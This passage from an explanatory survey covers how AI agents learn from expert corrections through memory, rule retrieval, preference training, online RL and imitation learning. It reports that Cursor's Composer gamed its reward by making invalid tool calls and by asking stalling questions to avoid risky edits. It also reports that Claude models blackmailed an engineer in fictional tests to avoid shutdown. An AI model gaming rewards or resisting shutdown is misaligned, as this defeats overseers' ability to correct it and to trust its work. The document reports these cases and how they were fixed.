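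Retrieving rules by similarity works for the PostgreSQL rule, because later SQL questions resemble it, but works badly for formatting rules. "Include USD next to amounts" looks nothing like a question about a company called Beta, even though the answer will contain amounts. Vahdat and Vaezipoor therefore have a language model label each rule as format or content, and the agent gets the format rules before it starts.

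The agent receives a content rule only at its trigger, the point in the original session where knowing the rule would have prevented the mistake. For the PostgreSQL rule, that is just before the agent writes a query. If the agent spends ten steps reading documents first, it can receive the rule at the eleventh step instead of at the top of a long prompt, where the model may overlook it.

Experts may also disagree. If one colleague wants PostgreSQL and another wants MySQL, the system keeps both rules and applies the one set by the person now asking. If that person has set neither, it follows the majority, and if there is no majority, it applies no rule.

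### Which component should change

Databricks' agent writes a search query, retrieves documents and then writes an answer. If the agent applies the PostgreSQL comment only when writing the answer, it may have to write PostgreSQL code from a page about MySQL. If it applies the comment only to the search, it may find the right page and still give a generic answer. When a user later asks for the difference between two dates, the agent adapts both the search and the answer. In Airbnb's pilot, the separate questions about documents, missing knowledge and drafts made it easier to assign feedback to a component, because each answer already pointed to one.

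If a language model judges the agent's answers, that model may need the comment too. A judge that hasn't been given the PostgreSQL preference will approve weekofyear(). In a similar example from Databricks' *MemAlign*, a judge passes a revenue query as correct and efficient, but an expert rejects it because it uses raw tables instead of the company's certified view and doesn't exclude cancelled orders or convert currencies.

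MemAlign uses experts' comments to teach the judge, storing the lessons in two memories. Semantic memory holds general principles, and the judge reads all of them every time. Episodic memory holds particular cases, and the judge reads only those most similar to the one it is judging, five in Databricks' tests. Judges improved visibly after 2 to 10 examples. Adapting a judge to up to 50 examples cost about $0.03 and took 40 seconds, compared with $1 to $5 and 9 to 85 minutes for programs that search automatically for a better prompt. On new examples, MemAlign did better than those programs at judging whether answers were correct and about as well on the other criteria.

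These are the vendor's own results, and they are about the judge. A better judge helps a company notice that the agent is still writing MySQL, but someone must then change the agent.

### What 32 comments changed

Databricks tested its question-answering agent on DocsQA, a set of questions and reference answers about its own documentation. The researchers used a list of expert expectations to write short comments on a few of the agent's answers, then tested the agent on held-out questions. With 32 comments, adherence to the expectations rose from 11.7% to nearly 80%. Completeness, which measures how well an answer matches the reference, rose by 12 percentage points.

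This is again the vendor's own test, scored by two language models. Adherence also measures whether the agent follows expectations stated in the comments. An agent that hasn't been told about PostgreSQL will fail such a test however well it knows SQL, so a low starting score is expected. The gain still shows that the agent applied those expectations to new questions. The rise in completeness is better evidence of general improvement, because the reference answers did not depend on the comments.

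Databricks compared its agent with systems that had received no comments. The test therefore can't show whether retrieving the relevant comments works better than pasting all 32 into every prompt, which would be easy to do with comments this short.

Zhou and colleagues did make that kind of comparison, using rules drawn from one person's history of correcting coding agents. Six models attempted 19 new tasks with 29 checks on whether they followed the person's preferences. The models passed 31.6% of the checks without any rules, 55.0% with all 29 rules in the prompt, and 54.0% with only the relevant ones, so selecting rules made almost no difference for a collection this small. Mem0, a widely used memory system that extracts and retrieves information from past conversations, reached 42.5%.

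### Knowing a rule and following it

Even when given the right rules, the agents failed nearly half of the checks. Some repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it. To address this, Zhou and colleagues attach a test to each rule where a reliable one exists, and send the work back if it fails the test. For the PostgreSQL rule, the obvious test would be to run the query in PostgreSQL. With scoped rules and explicit checks, the pass rate rose to 70.1%.

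The researchers then tested the whole process with simulated users, who corrected the agent during a learning phase. They then froze the agent's memory and gave it new tasks without further corrections. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol violated at least one preference in every round without memory and in 93% of rounds with Mem0. Giving it the relevant rules as plain text cut that share to 55.5%, and adding the checks cut it to 39.2%.

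The agents' scores on the tasks themselves barely changed. The agents had learned how the user wanted things done, which need not make the work more correct. When the feedback concerned the quality of the work, scores improved somewhat. On new coding tasks, Sol's first submission scored 38.6 with memory and 37.0 without it. Its final submission, after more conversation with the simulated user, scored 68.2 with memory and 62.8 without it.

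Vahdat and Vaezipoor's benchmark, DC-Bench, tests whether an agent can apply a correction to a new subject or only recall it. Each of the 71 scenarios starts with a real agent session on financial analysis or customer support, in which the agent uses mock tools with fixed outputs. The researchers add corrections about one company, Acme, and then ask about another, Beta. Every test uses the same agent, Claude Opus 4.7, and only the remembered text differs. GPT-4 grades the results against a list of criteria, and software checks definite requirements, such as which tools the agent called.

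| What the agent had | All 71 scenarios | Eight scenarios on scope |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 10% | 50% |
| Mem0, which stores facts | 12% | 45% |
| Zep, which stores facts | 15% | 57% |
| AWM, which stores workflows | 34% | 39% |
| Memp, which stores procedures | 49% | 45% |
| Extracts from past sessions, found by similarity | 55% | 65% |
| Rules with triggers (Decision Context) | 95% | 96% |

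In some of the scope scenarios, as in the charting question, the agent should ignore the correction. In one that tests for harmful transfer, the agent scored 100% without memory and 40% with extracts from past sessions. Three intermediate versions of the researchers' own system scored zero, and only the final one got back to 100%. A test limited to cases where the correction applies would have missed these failures.

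The final version also used far less text, about 159 tokens (word fragments) per question compared with 1,705 for the extracts. Adding a one-sentence reason to each rule made no difference or slightly lowered scores, because the model sometimes evaluated the reason and overrode the rule. A company can keep the reasons on file for its staff and give the agent only the rules.

The 95% score probably makes the system look better than it is. The same team built the benchmark, the grading criteria, the winning system and the adapted versions of AWM and Memp, and it ran Mem0 and Zep in only one configuration. The final version added several features at once, so the test can't show how much the wording, the triggers or the placement contributed. However, the score stayed between 93% and 97% on five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

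### Rules and remembered cases

An agent can learn the PostgreSQL preference from a general instruction or from the weekofyear() exchange itself. Hassell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory*. Their agent first answers a training question. A critic, the same model in a different role, then sees the correct answer and writes a critique in three parts. The first part restates the correct answer and judges the agent's attempt, the second explains this particular case, and the third draws a lesson for similar ones. The researchers included the first part because critics sometimes kept their own wrong answer even after seeing the right one.

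For episodic memory, the agent reads the five most similar past questions with their critiques. For semantic memory, it reads one summary of advice drawn from all of them. The researchers tested six models on seven sets of questions, three factual or logical and four about individuals' tastes in games, books, anime and films.

| Memory | Gain over no memory | Gain over similar questions with correct answers only |
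|---|---|---|
| Past cases with critiques | 7.6 points | 4.1 points |
| Summary of advice | 3.7 points | 0.2 points |
| Both | 8.1 points | 4.6 points |

The summary alone did no better than showing the agent a few solved examples (95% confidence interval for the difference, −2.3 to 2.8 points). A summary drops detail that a difficult case may need. In Databricks' own test of MemAlign, removing either kind of memory also made the judge worse. It therefore seems sensible to keep the original exchange alongside the general rule, as long as the agent retrieves the exchange only for similar questions.

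The gains were largest for personal tastes, about which the models had no prior information, and smallest for PubMed, a set of technical medical questions. Knowing a few of a person's favourite books makes it much easier to predict what else they will like, but a fact about one drug rarely helps with a question about another.

The feedback in this study consisted of correct answers with critiques written by a model, and real experts' comments may be less reliable. The agents would often have followed bad comments. GPT-5 solved 81.6% of a set of sorting puzzles unaided, but only 26% when given critiques that argued for a wrong answer. An expert who wrongly claims that PostgreSQL supports weekofyear() could do lasting damage.

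Some rules can be written as programs. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that received simulated corrections for 299 questions about clinical trials. It turned them into 24 short programs for working out values and 72 approved queries for selecting trials. When the experiment was repeated with corrections from only half of the trials, the share of correct values on the other half rose from 84.1% to 90.5%, a gain that could not have come from memorised answers. In this design, experts must still approve each rule.

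### MemoryBench

These results suggest that an agent can learn a good deal from a few comments, but Ai, Tang and colleagues (2026) reached a much less encouraging conclusion in *MemoryBench*. They assembled 11 public datasets in English and Chinese, whose tasks include answering questions about long conversations, drafting court judgments, writing stories and summarising science for the public. A language model played the user and commented on the agent's answers to the training tasks. Each memory system stored these conversations, and the researchers then tested it on new tasks.

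They compared three dedicated memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS) with plain retrieval, which just searches the stored text. The underlying model was the small Qwen3-8B. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| System | General | Academic | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.652 | 0.715 | 0.464 |
| Plain retrieval, best of four versions | 0.658 | 0.719 | 0.501 |
| A-Mem | 0.624 | 0.711 | 0.468 |
| Mem0 | not tested | 0.697 | 0.445 |
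| MemoryOS | 0.589 | 0.621 | 0.429 |

Picking the best of four versions favours plain retrieval, but the three memory systems also did badly against the model without memory. Ai and colleagues grouped the tasks by subject and again by input and output length. Across both groupings, the memory systems won only 3 of 19 comparisons with that model.

The memory systems failed to carry lessons from one case to the next, even though the feedback was useful. When the model answered the same question again after seeing the simulated user's comments, its answers usually improved. On one set of writing tasks, its average score rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10. In a check on 200 tasks, people found the simulated comments more plausible than human-written ones 59% of the time.

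### Why the results differ

The most important difference is how closely the later tasks resemble the earlier ones. Databricks asked about one company's documentation. Vahdat and Vaezipoor wrote each scenario around particular corrections and started each with an empty memory. In MemoryBench, one store holds comments on tasks from several datasets, and a complaint about one short story may not apply to the next. Ai and colleagues warn that irrelevant memories make answers worse, as the PostgreSQL rule would if the agent retrieved it for a question about charts. The small gains on PubMed in Hassell and colleagues' study fit this explanation. So does *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), in which agents worked through three related tasks. After two rounds of simulated feedback, they did at least as well as agents that criticised and rewrote each draft.

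The feedback also took different forms. A correction like "Answers must work in PostgreSQL" is already almost a rule, while MemoryBench supplies whole conversations about particular answers, and the memory system has to extract the lesson from them. Ai and colleagues point out that Mem0 and MemoryOS treat everything they store as facts, including comments on how well the agent did a task. Developers had tested such systems mainly on finding facts in long conversations, which is a different skill from learning from feedback.

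The studies also measured success differently. Agents without memory started at 11.7% on Databricks' adherence measure and 10% on DC-Bench because they couldn't guess unstated preferences, so they had a lot of room to improve. MemoryBench mostly scores the overall quality of an answer, which is already fairly good when a capable model works without any comments. Zhou and colleagues saw both effects in one experiment, where preference violations fell sharply but task scores hardly changed.

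Finally, the studies use different baselines. Databricks compared against systems that had no feedback, whereas MemoryBench gave plain retrieval the same conversations as the memory systems. The studies agree where they overlap, with Mem0 doing poorly in *Decision Context*, *TellOnce* and *MemoryBench*. The strong results come from systems designed specifically for corrections, and none of their makers reports a score on MemoryBench.

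A larger model helped only a little. When Ai and colleagues repeated the test with a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the best plain retrieval method did better than using no memory in all three domains. The dedicated memory systems still fell short on general and academic tasks, though A-Mem and Mem0 helped on legal ones.

Later results on the benchmark are similar. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with MemoryBench, tested five memory systems on two small models. The systems beat the model without memory in 6 of 38 comparisons.

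Wang and colleagues also tested whether turning the feedback into explicit rules would solve the problem, as the results of *Decision Context* might suggest. Qwen3-8B distilled the simulated users' comments into short rules, and the system retrieved those that seemed relevant to each new task. This lowered the score from 74.4 to 72.4 at best on tasks with short inputs and long outputs, and from 72.4 to 67.7 at best on tasks where both were short. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to rules that looked similar to a new question but often didn't apply to it. A stronger model, like the one used in *Decision Context*, might write better rules. Using the same feedback to train small sets of additional weights raised the score on the first group of tasks to 77.1.

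## Changing the model's weights with corrections

A stored rule works only if the system retrieves it at the right moment and the agent follows it. Weight adaptation needs neither step, because training changes the numbers the model uses to compute everything it writes. But after training, nobody can read, edit or delete an individual lesson.

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Training on a correction makes some replies more probable and others less. Developers often freeze the original weights and train only a small set of added ones, called a LoRA adapter, which they can remove if the result is bad.

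In the headphones example, *x* is the customer's message. The agent's draft, *y*, is "Our 30-day return period has ended." The clerk's edit, *y′*, is "You can return a Christmas present until 31 January."

### Copying the correction

The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to write what the expert wrote. With *n* corrections, training minimises

−(1/n) Σ log π(y′ | x),

where π(*y′* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to the corrected reply. The loss falls as that probability rises.

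Training on the clerk's version teaches the model to copy every word of it, including the words the clerk left alone. If the clerk hurriedly corrects the refund decision but leaves a stiff opening sentence, the model learns both. The draft isn't used in the loss, so the model gets no direct signal about what was wrong with it.

### Preferring the correction to the draft

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a method that uses both versions. For each pair, direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises

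−log σ( β log [π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)] − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] ).

- π is the model in training, and π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, called the reference.
- π(*y′* | *x*) / π₀(*y′* | *x*) is how many times more probable the correction has become. Its logarithm is positive if the probability has risen and negative if it has fallen. The other ratio does the same for the draft.
- β controls how closely training holds the model to the reference.
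- σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, the model's implied probability that the expert prefers the correction.

Before training, both ratios are 1, so the input to σ is 0, its output is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the clerk's reply and halves that of the refusal. With β at 0.1, the loss falls only to 0.63, so training still pushes strongly for further changes to the model. With β at 0.5, the same change lowers the loss to 0.41. A large β therefore allows training to stop sooner, with the model closer to where it started.

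The formula comes from an older procedure with two stages. Developers first train a separate reward model to predict people's preferences, assuming that the probability of preferring *y′* to *y* is σ(*r*(*x*, *y′*) − *r*(*x*, *y*)), where *r* is the reward. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the reference. The best possible model under that penalty satisfies

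π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible reply. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

*Z*(*x*) is impractical to compute, but it is the same for both replies, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. This leaves the expression inside σ in the DPO loss. The language model thus serves as its own reward model, and the second stage is no longer needed.

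Each pair affects the model most while the model ranks the draft above the correction, and less as the ranking improves. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this weighting. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions.

### Learning from the customer's next message

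*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes a way to train a model on customer messages such as "But they were a present", which contain neither a corrected reply nor a preference between two drafts. The training is based on how the model would have written its draft if it had already seen the customer's message.

The model rereads the conversation with the later message *o* added, and scores its own draft again. For each token *t*, with *s* standing for the part of the draft before it, the learning signal is

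A = log [π(t | x, o, s) / π(t | x, s)].

Suppose the model gave the word "ended" a probability of 0.8 when it wrote the refusal, but only 0.1 after reading that the headphones were a present. Then *A* is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, and training makes that word less likely in similar conversations. When *A* is positive, training makes the token more likely.

Distillation means training one model to match another's probabilities. Here the same model plays both parts, so the method is a form of self-distillation. Its loss adds up, over all positions in the draft,

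KL( π(· | x, s) ‖ π(· | x, o, s) ),

where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Training holds the version that has seen the message fixed during each update and moves the other towards it.

In one of the study's examples, a user asks for a drafted email to be more formal, and words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get strongly negative values. When the user instead asks for 27 times 4, the values stay close to zero, so an irrelevant message has little effect on the model. The method doesn't work when the model can't interpret a complaint, because there is then nothing to distil.

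The researchers trained models on about 14,000 conversations from WildChat, selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on all five measures. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following precise instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B gained about half as much on the two main measures, and its performance on mathematics and coding fell slightly.

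These gains are modest, but the earlier attempt to train on rewritten answers to WildChat complaints lowered scores on complex requests. The models and tests also differed, so the method may not be the only reason for the better results.

The same paper reports much faster learning for individual users. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, the trained model beat its original version more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's taste after 250 exchanges, the model adapted to the new taste. A language model both played the user and judged the results, so the feedback was probably clearer than a real customer's. The method also can't distinguish a sincere user from one trying to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

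### Which signal suits which correction

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, analysed when each kind of training works best. They point out that the amount of editing also shows how bad the draft was. A developer can train a model to predict how much editing a reply will need, then use reinforcement learning to find replies that need little.

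Their theory assumes that people are more likely to edit a worse reply into a better one than the reverse. If γ is the smallest chance that a single edit produces the ideal reply, they prove that the distance between the edited replies and the ideal is at most (1 − γ) times the distance between the drafts and the ideal. A model that copies the edits perfectly is as far from the ideal as the edits are. If γ is 0.3, as much as 70% of the original distance may remain, however many edits the shop collects.

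Preference training can in principle go further, because even a partial edit shows which way to improve the reply. Its guarantee depends on examples that cover the kinds of reply the model might write. Learning from the amount of editing is the most efficient choice when the examples cover the good replies reasonably well and that amount is easy to predict.

Misra and colleagues then tested copying and preference training with simulated users whose tastes the agent had to infer. These users were either thorough editors, who fixed everything they disliked, or partial editors, who fixed only some of it. The trained agents wrote 200 summaries or emails for a thorough editor. The table shows how much editing the replies needed, as a fraction of their length.

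| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copying | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Several models, chosen by results | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, copying worked much better on thorough edits than on partial ones. DPO worked better on partial edits, but on thoroughly edited summaries it did worse than no training. Some DPO models had learned to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the output. Adding the two losses fixed most of these problems for summaries but not for emails.

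The last row comes from training several models and having a program increasingly use whichever one users edit least. This method had the smallest worst-case shortfall, though by a negligible margin. A shop unsure how thorough its clerks are could do the same, if it can accept a few inferior replies while the program compares the models.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports less favorable results from training with all three methods on simulated feedback from MemoryBench, the benchmark on which memory systems had done badly. Qwen3-8B averaged 49.2 without training, 47.8 with DPO, 48.6 with copying and 49.6 with self-distillation. All three methods lowered the score of a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model.

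Li and colleagues blame scope, the same problem that written rules have. Their system splits each message into parts and sorts them into fixes that every good answer to the request needs, optional refinements, and parts that offer no reliable lesson. The system trains fixes into the model's default behaviour through self-distillation. A second adapter learns to decide whether a refinement is worth adding to a finished reply, and it usually leaves the reply unchanged. The average scores rose to 55.9 for Qwen and 53.2 for Ministral. When the researchers also trained Ministral's refinements into its default behaviour, its score fell to 51.1.

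In the simulated data, 97% of tasks had feedback that was relevant, specific and possible to act on, compared with 50% in a collection from real users. Results with simulated users, including those of Misra and colleagues, may therefore overstate what a company would get from its own logs. After the Ministral model was trained on the real feedback, its win rate on new user requests rose by only about one point, although its score on a test of following instructions rose by nearly four.

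### Thirty people and 600 tasks

The most complete test with real people is *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, a September 2026 study led by Carnegie Mellon University. Fifteen doctoral students in computer science worked with an agent to write abstracts for prize-winning research papers from each paper's title and introduction. Fifteen people with data analysis experience worked with an agent on charts. In each group, five people had an agent that adapted through its context, five had one that adapted through its weights, and five had one that did not adapt. Everyone did 20 tasks, and every agent started from the same model, Qwen3.6-35B.

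In each session, the agent wrote a draft, and the person edited it, changed the plan, sent messages or adjusted the grading criteria until they were satisfied. The system then updated the agent before the next task. For context adaptation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned the person's actions into remembered preferences, such as bold titles on figures, and step-by-step procedures.

Weight adaptation used DPO, with the final version as the preferred output and the agent's first attempt as the rejected one. Since the final version usually took several rounds of help, the system condensed the process into one sequence of actions, as if the agent had worked alone. This trained the agent to produce the finished work right away instead of waiting for a person. Because there was little data, the system also generated new attempts during training and used them as additional rejected examples.

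The researchers had tried other methods first. Reinforcement learning against the criteria stalled at scores of 30% to 40%, apparently because the agent almost never produced expert-style work to reinforce. Self-distillation also did worse than DPO with so few examples.

Each task's score is the share of the final criteria that the agent's first draft met, before the person helped with that task, so the score on the twelfth task reflects only what the agent learned from the first eleven. For comparison, an unadapted agent attempted the same tasks, and the researchers also graded the finished versions that people and agents produced together. Finally, the adapted agents did 30 held-out tasks without help.

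| Adaptation and task | Unadapted | Adapted | With the person's help | Held-out, unadapted | Held-out, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context, abstracts | 81.7 | 85.4 | 89.5 | 90.2 | 93.5 |
| Context, charts | 77.0 | 86.9 | 95.0 | 89.9 | 92.1 |
| Weights, abstracts | 82.8 | 86.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 93.0 |
| Weights, charts | 69.0 | 81.1 | 93.8 | 86.2 | 91.2 |

In every row, adaptation closed roughly half of the gap between the unadapted agent's work and the work people finished with it. All the gains were statistically significant across tasks, but each row covers only five people, so the gains are weaker evidence of how well adaptation would work for other people. The table also doesn't show whether changing the context or the weights worked better, because different people used each method and wrote different criteria.

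The study's headline figure for charts with weight adaptation is a relative gain of 20.9%, but its table shows a rise from 69.0 to 81.1, which is 12.1 points or 17.5%. The other three headline gains on these 20 tasks match the table. The held-out gains in the introduction also differ from the table. For context adaptation, the introduction gives 3.2% to 6.6%, but the gains calculated from the scores are 2.4% to 3.7%.

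### Whether the criteria favour the adapted agent

People settled the grading criteria while correcting the adapted agent, and the researchers then used the same criteria to grade the unadapted one. This could favour the adapted agent. If a person kept the layout of a chart it drafted, that layout might become a criterion that an equally good chart with a different layout would fail. Another bias favours the unadapted agent, because people write criteria about faults they see, and nobody was looking at faults that only the unadapted agent made.

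The ten people whose agents never adapted provide a partial check, because their criteria can't have come from an adapted agent's drafts. When the researchers used those sessions for context adaptation, scores rose from 80.8 to 84.9 for abstracts and from 66.4 to 75.6 for charts. These gains of 4.1 and 9.2 points are close to the 3.7 and 9.9 in the main experiment. But these criteria list the unadapted agent's faults, so its scores may be unusually low. The study reports no such check for weight adaptation.

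The held-out criteria are only partly independent, because Claude wrote them from general guidelines each person supplied and from themes that recurred in that person's sessions. The gains on those tasks were 2.2 to 5.0 points. It would be more convincing to show each expert unlabeled drafts from both agents and ask which one they would rather finish.

When the researchers gave the system only the written messages from the same sessions, leaving out people's edits and other actions, the gains shrank from 4.1 to 1.1 points for abstracts and from 9.2 to 1.6 for charts. This comparison covers only context adaptation, but it suggests that a shop that keeps clerks' comments and discards their edits would lose most of the improvement.

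### What the agents learned and what it cost

Agents did best with explicit conventions. In abstracts, they learned 70% to 74% of what people taught them about terminology and surface form, such as word limits and punctuation, but only 42% to 43% of what people taught them about how to frame the research problem and how specific to be. In charts, they met 94% of the requirements about HTML and 75% of those about showing the data accurately, but missed at least half of what people wanted for colour and emphasis.

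The study found that agents learned much the same things whether they adapted through weights or through context. It found little sign that training captured tacit judgment that nobody can put into a written rule.

Weight-adapted agents were cheaper to run than context-adapted agents, which read their lessons from text. They took in 63% fewer tokens on abstracts and 88% fewer on charts. They also wrote 9% less on abstracts and 4% less on charts than the unadapted agent, while the context-adapted agents wrote 20% and 6% more, mostly in longer messages to the user. These figures leave out the cost of training, which a shop with few cases per clerk might never recover.

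Much of what the agent learned was specific to one person. On abstracts, weight adaptation raised success by 9.4 points on criteria unique to one person but by only 1.9 on those most participants shared. For charts, the gains were 13.8 and 8.8. Combining several people's lessons in one agent gave mixed results. Training on everyone's data together improved charts by 3.3 points but made abstracts worse by 2.3, while averaging the separately trained adapters improved abstracts by 1.0. The study did not solve this problem, which a shop would face if its ten clerks shared one agent.

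### Coding tools that retrain within hours

Companies with very many users can train on much simpler signals. Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with one key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) report that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day and explain how Cursor trains it on acceptances and rejections.

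Suppose Cursor wants the model to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance, *p*, is at least 25%. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The expected reward for a suggestion is then

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. The model never has to state *p*. Training makes rewarded suggestions more likely and penalised ones less likely, so the model learns when to stay silent. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also takes account of the size of a suggestion.

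This calculation needs suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each update to users before it can compute the next. In 2025, one round took an hour and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures describe similar use, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer to dismiss.

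Cursor later applied the approach to its Composer agent. In the live test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted slightly more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens of usage data, turns users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights, and tests for regressions before releasing the new version.

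Composer also learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. Cursor at first threw out examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Benchmarks such as *HiL-Bench* reward agents for asking questions, but Composer asked these to avoid the task. Cursor's staff noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

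In *The road to better completions*, GitHub also reports that training its Copilot tool for the highest acceptance rate could favour many short, simple suggestions. The company now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code, and reports a 20% rise in that measure. It trains dozens of candidate models a month and tests each offline, then with its own staff, then on users.

All these figures come from the companies that sell the tools, and they measure whether users keep the output, not whether it is correct. It is also hard to credit live feedback with a product's progress. Cursor attributes the improvement in its later Composer 2.5 model to larger-scale training, more complex simulated tasks and new learning methods.

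### How far the training carries

A clerk corrects particular cases, and the shop hopes the agent will do better on cases that look quite different. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of transfer in ethical behaviour. Anthropic had found that its models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. On three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

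The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning openly about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The AI did the right thing in both sets, so the reasoning probably made most of the difference.

An even better set of examples, in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, looked nothing like the test. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked about as well as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. Training on the advice also did best on a broader automated audit of the model's conduct, where training on examples close to the test brought no improvement. A company that trains on corrections and then tests on similar cases could mistake a narrow fix for a general one.

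The quality of the example answers mattered a lot. Claude revised each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. When the researchers skipped that revision, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time. According to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 until the account was published in May had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues caution that this doesn't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

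For the shop, this suggests training on replies that explain the January exception as well as replies that only give the refund. Reasons did not help in *Decision Context*, but the agent there only read them, whereas Anthropic trained its model to produce them. However, Anthropic's experiments are only indirect evidence about professional judgment, because they involved no expert corrections and used examples of ethical conduct written by Claude.

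What a model learns from an example also depends on its earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before fine-tuning them, and found that identical fine-tuning could produce different values in two models if those documents differed. A company that moves to a new base model therefore can't assume that retraining on its old corrections will have the same effect.

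## Training robots on expert takeovers

A robot takes hundreds of actions in a row, and each one changes what it sees next, so one mistake can lead to many more. A mistake in a drafted reply usually causes no others once a clerk corrects it. Robotics researchers have worked on the problem of compounding mistakes for more than 15 years and have produced the clearest evidence that expert corrections can improve an agent.

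### Why copying an expert fails over long tasks

The simplest way to train a robot is to record an expert doing the task, then train a model to choose the same action in the same situation. Roboticists call this behavioural cloning. Its weakness, as with other kinds of copying, is that the model learns only from what the expert happened to show it.

Suppose an agent learns to steer a kart around a video game track from recordings of an expert. The expert stays near the middle, so the recordings show how to steer only from there. If the agent drifts towards the edge, it reaches a situation the recordings never covered. It will probably steer badly, drift further and fall off, a problem called compounding error.

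Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how bad this can get. Let *T* be the number of decisions in the task, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the agent makes a mistake in the situations the expert visits. In the worst case, one mistake spoils every later decision, which adds a cost of up to *T*. The agent has *T* chances to make that mistake, each with probability ε, so

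J(agent) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε,

where *J* is the expected total cost of the task.

One lap of the kart game takes about 1,000 decisions. If the agent makes one mistake in every 10,000 decisions, the bound on the extra cost is 100 per lap. On a track twice as long, it is 400. This is a worst case, but in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of the task's length.

More demonstrations may not help an agent that learns by copying an expert. Ross and colleagues tested this in *Super Tux Kart*, on a track that floats in space. The agent fell off about as often when it learned from more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. An agent trained to copy it often got stuck right against an obstacle, where the expert had never been.

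### DAgger

The solution is to collect the expert's actions in situations that the agent itself reaches. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm by Ross and colleagues, does this.

1. The expert does the task, and the system trains a first agent to copy the recordings.
2. The agent does the task, and the system records every situation it reaches, including those caused by its mistakes.
3. The expert gives the action they would have taken in each of those situations.
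4. The system adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new agent on the whole collection.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then keeps the agent that does best on a validation test.

The expert can also choose some of the actions in early rounds. Otherwise, a poor first agent may spend most of its time in situations a better one would never reach.

For this method, let ε be the error rate in situations the agent itself reaches. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert controls everything afterwards. Then

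J(agent) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

To prove this, Ross and colleagues start with the expert making every decision and hand control to the agent one decision at a time. Each handover adds at most *u*, and only if the agent and the expert choose different actions. Over *T* decisions, this adds at most *uT*ε. The full guarantee for DAgger also includes a constant, and the number of rounds it requires grows roughly in proportion to *uT*. The guarantee still depends on a model that can copy the expert well across all the collected situations.

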